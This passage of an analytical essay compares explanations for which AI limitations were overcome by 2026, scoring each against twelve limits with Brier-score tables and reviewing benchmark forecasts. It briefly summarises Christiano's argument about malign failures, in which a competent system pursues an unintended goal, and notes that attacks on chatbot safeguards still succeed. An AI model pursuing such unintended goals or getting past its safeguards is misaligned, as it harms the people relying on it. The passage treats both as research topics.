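| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |

Some participants also gave ranges they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. Depending on the benchmark, 70% to 87% of those ranges contained it, so on average participants were about as uncertain as they should have been.

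This suggests that the bias has shrunk, but the participants were unusual. The organisers recruited them mainly through a newsletter and social media posts about AI, and half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. They also forecast only about a year ahead. The near-perfect FrontierMath forecast is partly a coincidence, because predictions made before OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 were about 30% too low and later ones were about 10% too high. None of the five benchmarks measured robustness to attack, so nobody knows whether the same people would have overestimated robustness.

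Forecasts for 2026 suggest that people still underestimate AI's progress, especially in mathematics. In January, Cotra listed tasks that AI had about an 80% or a 20% chance of managing by the end of the year. Cotra checked them in August in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). Overall, milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than expected, with mathematics well ahead. Several systems had earned perfect scores at that year's Mathematical Olympiad, and AI had settled more than a dozen open mathematical questions. Cotra had given AI only a 20% chance of writing a paper good enough for a top journal, and now thought it had done so "in spirit", although its explanations were still poor.

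AI's progress in practical organisation only roughly matched the forecasts. Cotra had given AI an 80% chance of being able to organise a child's birthday party and could not tell whether it now could. AI was still far from organising a wedding for 100 guests, to which Cotra had given a 20% chance, and Cotra expected weak reliability and judgement to be a serious obstacle. Cotra alone made the ten predictions, and graded them with help from AI models. Cotra also warns that the tasks were chosen partly because they were easy to specify, which tends to make them easier for AI, so the forecasts may give too favourable a picture of progress on messier work.

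## Which explanation would have sorted the limits correctly in 2019

One way to compare the five explanations of why AI overcame some limits first is to work out what each would have led a forecaster to predict in December 2019. An explanation is more credible if it would have kept the forecaster from expecting robots to fold laundry before AI did research mathematics.

### Rules for a fair test

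The explanation must be one that somebody could have stated by December 2019. The forecaster may use only facts known at the time, and must answer "falls" or "stands" for each of the twelve limits without looking at the outcome. If the explanation gives no clear answer for a limit, the forecaster records "no answer".

Suppose the forecaster gives each answer a probability of 80% and treats a silence as 50%. On the Brier score, where lower is better, a right answer then costs 0.04, a wrong one 0.64 and a silence 0.25. Someone who is right on ten of the twelve limits scores

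(10 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64) / 12 = 0.14

A forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. One who answers every row with 80% confidence has to get at least eight of the twelve right to beat that.

Five of the limits have only partly fallen, so the outcomes need a cut-off as well. A strict count treats those five as standing, leaving four fallen and eight standing. A lenient count treats them as fallen, for a total of nine fallen and three standing.

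Common sense deserves less weight than the other limits. One group had already come close to human accuracy on the Winograd sentences in November 2019, so a forecaster could have sorted this limit correctly just by reading the latest results.

### What the evidence looked like at the time

The clearest published trends were the scaling curves that Hestness and colleagues had measured in 2017. In *Beyond Human-Level Accuracy*, they used such curves to estimate how much more data each task would need to reach the experts' accuracy targets: 33 times more for speech recognition, 81 times for images, 100 times for predicting words, 750 times for translation and 971 times for predicting characters. They thought the speech and image targets might not be far off, but saw major challenges in language. Anyone who ranked the tasks by these estimates would have expected language to improve last.

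Other results from 2019 suggested the opposite. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu et al., 2019) reported that GPT-2, OpenAI's language model with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 55 on a test of answering questions in conversation, although it had only learned to predict the text of web pages. GPT-2 matched or beat three of four comparison systems without using the test's 127,000 training examples, and its results on many tasks rose steadily with model size. In April, *Import AI 143* (Clark, 2019) reported that researchers had replaced GLUE, a set of language tests only a year old, because systems had improved faster than expected.

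DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself. In *What can machine learning do?*, Brynjolfsson and Mitchell (2017) had explained that such games suit machine learning because a computer can simulate them quickly and perfectly, and so can collect millions of examples that are already labelled. They added that most real tasks have no perfect simulator.

The evidence on adversarial images was mixed. For about five years, researchers had proposed defences and others had kept breaking them. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini recalls writing paper after paper that broke defences. But the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by about 15 points between 2018 and 2019, and a straight line through those two records passes 100% in 2022. A similar plot from 2020 made Carlini fairly optimistic, because extending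 its trend gave an accuracy of around 90% a few years later. Progress then levelled off. To predict that in 2019, a forecaster would have had to trust the history of broken defences over the trend.

### Sutton's argument for computation

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, gave the best-known argument for expecting limits to be overcome. He argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use more computation had beaten methods built on human knowledge. The underlying reason is that computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper. A research project is too short for its members to notice this, so they treat computation as fixed and try to improve their methods by building in what they know about the problem.

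In the pattern Sutton described, researchers build knowledge into their systems, which helps in the short term, but progress then levels off and a breakthrough eventually comes from scaling up search and learning instead. In chess, the program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. Go followed the same course twenty years later, with programs that also learned from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems based on knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and deep learning later beat those methods. In vision, networks that learn from data replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes. Sutton concluded that researchers should build in only the methods for discovering knowledge, because the world is too complicated to write down.

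As a forecasting rule, Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" implies that every task will eventually be solved. It favours one approach over another but does not distinguish tasks that will be solved soon from tasks that will take decades. Its four examples also concern average-case performance, such as winning matches or recognising speech. Go is one of them, and superhuman Go programs later lost to a strategy that amateurs can learn.

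The machine-learning researcher Max Welling added a missing condition within weeks. According to Clark, he replied that developers can leave out human knowledge only when they have enough data, and gave driverless cars as a case where more computation would not solve most problems. Sutton has since questioned whether language models are an example of the lesson. He said in 2025 that they use massive computation but are also a way of putting in a lot of human knowledge (quoted in Rogers, 2026).

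### Christiano's argument about the worst case

In February 2018, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that powerful systems need more than good average performance on the training distribution, and that if a failure can quickly cause irreversible damage, the system must never fail too badly, even rarely or on unfamiliar inputs.

Christiano distinguished benign failures from malign ones. In a benign failure, the system meets a situation it can't handle and behaves erratically, or in a way that helps an attacker. In a malign failure, it stays competent but works towards a goal nobody intended. He thought it neither necessary nor possible to eliminate every benign failure, and hoped that malign failures were rarer and avoidable.

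There were three ways to look for these failures. The first was adversarial training, in which a second system searches for inputs that cause a catastrophe. The search can always miss something. Christiano imagined that finding the *N*th failure takes 2<sup>*N*</sup> seconds. The sixteenth would then take about 18 hours, the twenty-fifth about a year and the thirty-fifth about a thousand years, so testing would run out of time with many failures still unfound.

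Another was verification, which means proving that no input leads to bad behaviour. Such proofs are extremely hard for large networks, and they first require a precise definition of "bad behaviour". The last was transparency, which means inspecting how the network works inside. Christiano reasoned that a network becomes intelligent only through the parts that training exercises. A malign failure has to use those parts, so researchers might find its source by studying the network on ordinary training data.

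Christiano considered the problem one of the most likely reasons why safe AI might be impossible to build with existing methods, but he saw no decisive obstacle to any of the three approaches. Although the essay was not a forecast, it gives a reason to predict adversarial failures separately from average scores, since raising the average doesn't make the next failure any quicker to find.

### Five rules and twelve limits

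Each explanation can be reduced to a one-sentence rule:

- Coverage: a limit falls if developers can train on many examples like the test cases, and otherwise stands.
- Evaluation: a limit falls if researchers measure it on ordinary inputs, and stands if someone searches for inputs that cause failure.
- Physical data: a limit stands if the system has to learn from records of physical action.
- Architecture: a limit stands if critics have named a part that networks lack.
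- Checkability: a limit falls if a computer can mark new attempts without a person supplying the answers.

In the table, a dash means the rule gives no answer, and a question mark means the answer depends on how the forecaster reads the rule.

| Limit | Coverage | Evaluation | Physical data | Architecture | Checkability | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Need for large labelled datasets | falls | falls | – | stands | – | Partly fallen |
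| Common sense | falls | falls | – | stands | – | Fallen, disputed |
| Reading with distracting text | ? | stands | – | stands | – | Partly fallen |
| Combining known parts in new ways | ? | falls | – | stands | falls | Fallen, disputed |
| Mathematical reasoning | ? | falls | – | stands | falls | Fallen |
| Abstraction from few examples | ? | falls | – | stands | falls | Fallen |
| Adversarial images | ? | stands | – | stands | – | Standing |
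| Exploitable game-playing agents | ? | stands | – | – | falls | Standing |
| Shifted images | falls | falls | – | stands | – | Partly fallen |
| Long tail of driving | stands | falls | stands | stands | – | Partly fallen, disputed |
| Robot manipulation | stands | falls | stands | – | – | Partly fallen |
| Learning without forgetting | – | falls | – | stands | – | Standing |

The next table counts right answers, wrong answers and silences, and adds two forecasters who give the same answer every time.

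| Rule | Strict count: right, wrong, silent | Brier score | Lenient count: right, wrong, silent | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 3, 2, 7 | 0.26 | 3, 2, 7 | 0.26 |
| Evaluation | 7, 5, 0 | 0.29 | 10, 2, 0 | 0.14 |
| Physical data | 2, 0, 10 | 0.22 | 0, 2, 10 | 0.32 |
| Architecture | 6, 4, 2 | 0.28 | 2, 8, 2 | 0.48 |
| Checkability | 3, 1, 8 | 0.23 | 3, 1, 8 | 0.23 |
| "Everything stands" | 8, 4, 0 | 0.24 | 3, 9, 0 | 0.49 |
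| "Everything falls" | 4, 8, 0 | 0.44 | 9, 3, 0 | 0.19 |

No rule does well on both counts. The evaluation rule has the best single result, 0.14, but only if the limit on household robots is treated as fallen even though the robot fails 44% of its trials. On the strict count, the rule does worse than predicting 50% for every limit, because the robot fails at tidying a living room even when nobody is attacking it.

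The architecture rule is wrong on all four limits that have fallen. Its score on the strict count looks respectable only because it almost always predicts "stands", and predicting that every time would have scored better. But it is the only rule that is right about forgetting.

The checkability explanation correctly sorts the three limits where a program can test an answer, but it sorts games incorrectly. A Go program can score every game it plays against itself, but this tests it only against the moves that it and its copies try, and an attacker tries others.

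### Combining the rules

Since the rules fail in different cases, a forecaster might do better by asking three questions. Do researchers score success on ordinary inputs? Can developers gather or generate relevant data cheaply? Can a computer check the answers? The forecaster would expect a limit to fall if the first answer is yes and at least one of the others is too, and to stand otherwise.

This combined rule gives the same answers as the evaluation rule on ten limits. It differs on driving and robots, which it moves from "falls" to "stands" because the data were expensive and no computer could reliably check the result. It is right on nine limits by the strict count (Brier score 0.19) and eight by the lenient count (0.24). It gets forgetting wrong on both counts, since developers could easily keep examples of old tasks.

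So the combined rule sorts more limits correctly on the strict count, and the evaluation rule sorts more correctly on the lenient one. The difference comes entirely from two limits that have each partly fallen. The question about checking hardly matters here, because programs can generate practice problems in algebra or SCAN's artificial language as easily as they can check them. ARC is a possible exception, because Chollet designed the puzzles so that practice would not help, but a program can still test a guessed rule against a puzzle's worked examples.

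Comparing pairs of limits avoids having to choose a cut-off. There are 47 pairs with different statuses, such as mathematics, which has fallen, and driving, which has partly fallen. The combined rule separates 27 of these pairs and puts 24 in the right order. The evaluation rule separates 21 and puts 20 in the right order. The combined rule gets four more pairs right but also two more wrong, so the difference is too small to show which rule is better.

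### How much of this is hindsight?

Hindsight can easily improve the score of the coverage explanation. For six limits, the explanation's predictions depend on whether examples generated by a program count. If they do, the limit on mathematics should have fallen, but so should the one on adversarial images, because a computer can produce unlimited altered photographs. If they don't, both limits should have remained. A supporter who already knew the outcomes could choose whichever reading fit each limit, get all six right, and improve the score from 0.26 to 0.16.

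The combined rule has the same weakness on robots. It scores well only if the forecaster decided that robot data were hard to collect, and many people in 2019 would have disagreed. *Simulation Substitutes for Data* describes researchers using simulated environments to fill gaps in their data that year, and OpenAI had just trained its Rubik's Cube hand entirely in simulation. A forecaster impressed by this would have answered "falls", and the strict score would then be 0.24, no better than "everything stands". The answer on driving is safer, because Welling had given it in April 2019.

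It was also not obvious that adversarial failures would last. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) reports that safety researchers often assumed systems would naturally become more robust as they became more capable. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell gave spam filtering as an encouraging example. Filters keep up with spammers partly because new messages arrive quickly relative to how fast spam changes, so developers can retrain in time.

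Their article is also the best protection against hindsight, because it contains a real rule from 2017. They listed eight features of tasks that suit machine learning:

1. The inputs and outputs are well defined.
2. Large datasets exist, or developers can create them, for instance by simulation.
3. The task gives clear feedback on clear goals.
4. It needs no long chains of reasoning that depend on background knowledge or common sense.
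5. Nobody needs a detailed explanation of the answer.
6. Users can tolerate errors and do not need provably correct answers.
7. The pattern to be learned does not change quickly.
8. The task needs no special dexterity or mobility.

The second and third features are close to the combined rule's questions about data and checking, and the eighth correctly marks robots as hard. But a forecaster who required all eight would have wrongly marked common sense and mathematics as hard too. Common sense fails the fourth test, and research mathematics fails the fourth and sixth because it needs long arguments and provably correct results. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell also wrote in the article that machine learning works well when a computer can judge solutions as clearly right or wrong, which would have put mathematics among the easy cases.

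They were describing the methods of 2017 and expected other approaches to suit other tasks, so it would be unfair to call this a failed forecast. Their list included the right features before 2019, mixed with others that proved misleading. Seven years later, Hassabis (2024), the head of Google DeepMind, gave a shorter list in a Nobel lecture. He named three features of a suitable problem: a huge number of possible combinations to search, a clear objective, and either plenty of data or an accurate and efficient simulator. By then, successes such as AlphaGo had shown which features to keep.

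### Limits that researchers documented later

Twelve limits are too few to choose between rules this flexible. A better test uses limits that weren't considered when the rules were written. The table applies the evaluation rule and the combined rule to five limits that researchers documented after 2019.

| Later limit | Evaluation rule | Combined rule | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning unfamiliar games (ARC-AGI-3) | falls | falls | Best standard score rose from 0.51% to 81.2% in eight months |
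| Easy visual questions | falls | falls | Best models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts at an exam that also includes text |
| False answers about obscure facts | falls | stands | GPT-5 and Gemini 3 failed to recall 25% to 33% of stored facts without reasoning |
| Designing useful AI evaluations | falls | stands | METR's staff judged none of the models' designs useful |
| Attacks on chatbots' safeguards | stands | stands | Still succeeding in 2025 |

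The two rules give different predictions for obscure facts and for designing evaluations, and the combined rule is closer to correct on both. No program can generate a stranger's birthday, and computers can't yet judge whether a new evaluation is useful. Neither of these cases involves the physical world, so they are better evidence for the combined rule than driving and robots are.

The evidence is still thin. METR reported on the evaluations only in November 2026, and a newly documented limit has had little time to fall. ARC-AGI-3 would also have looked like a standing limit in its first month. Obscure facts are a mixed case, since a model that reasons first or looks facts up avoids much of the problem. Anyone filling in the table today also already knows the results.

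ARC-AGI-3 counts against the architecture rule, because scores rose steeply even on the standard setup.

Both rules separate ordinary inputs from hostile ones, but neither covers cases where a model gets the same input right on one run and wrong on another. This matters for the visual questions, because whether the model has overcome this limit depends on how many times in a row it must succeed.

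### Do any of the rules give dates?

None of the rules predicts when a limit will fall. It could be 2021 or 2060, so a forecaster could have sorted the limits correctly and still expected the Putnam competition to remain too hard for AI until mid-century. Sutton's examples show how much the timing can vary, since the same approach succeeded at Go about twenty years after it succeeded at chess.

Scaling curves come closest to sorting the limits correctly, because they can be used to estimate how much computation a target would take. Hestness and colleagues calculated that their target for predicting words needed a model with 23.8 billion parameters, and that one pass through the training data would take about 84 years on a single chip. A more efficient version of the model, divided among 2,048 chips, would finish a pass in about a week. When the target would be reached therefore depended mostly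 on whether anyone would pay for the chips. In 2020, GPT-3 had seven times as many parameters as the model they had projected.

Treating a high cost as a fixed limit is the opposite error. In July 2020, Thompson and colleagues extended the trends in several fields and concluded that deep learning could not reach their target benchmarks without a fundamental redesign. They did not expect anyone to supply the computation that the targets implied. To estimate from the cost when a target will be met, a forecaster also needs to predict budgets, chip prices and how quickly better methods will reduce the computation required.

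If a goal requires enough computation, we can at least rule out reaching it soon. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that human-level robustness on small photographs would take about 10<sup>30</sup> operations, a billion times the computation used for their record result. If that computation doubled every year and the methods stayed the same, reaching human level would take thirty years. But they published this estimate in 2024, and in 2019 no comparable scaling law for robustness existed.
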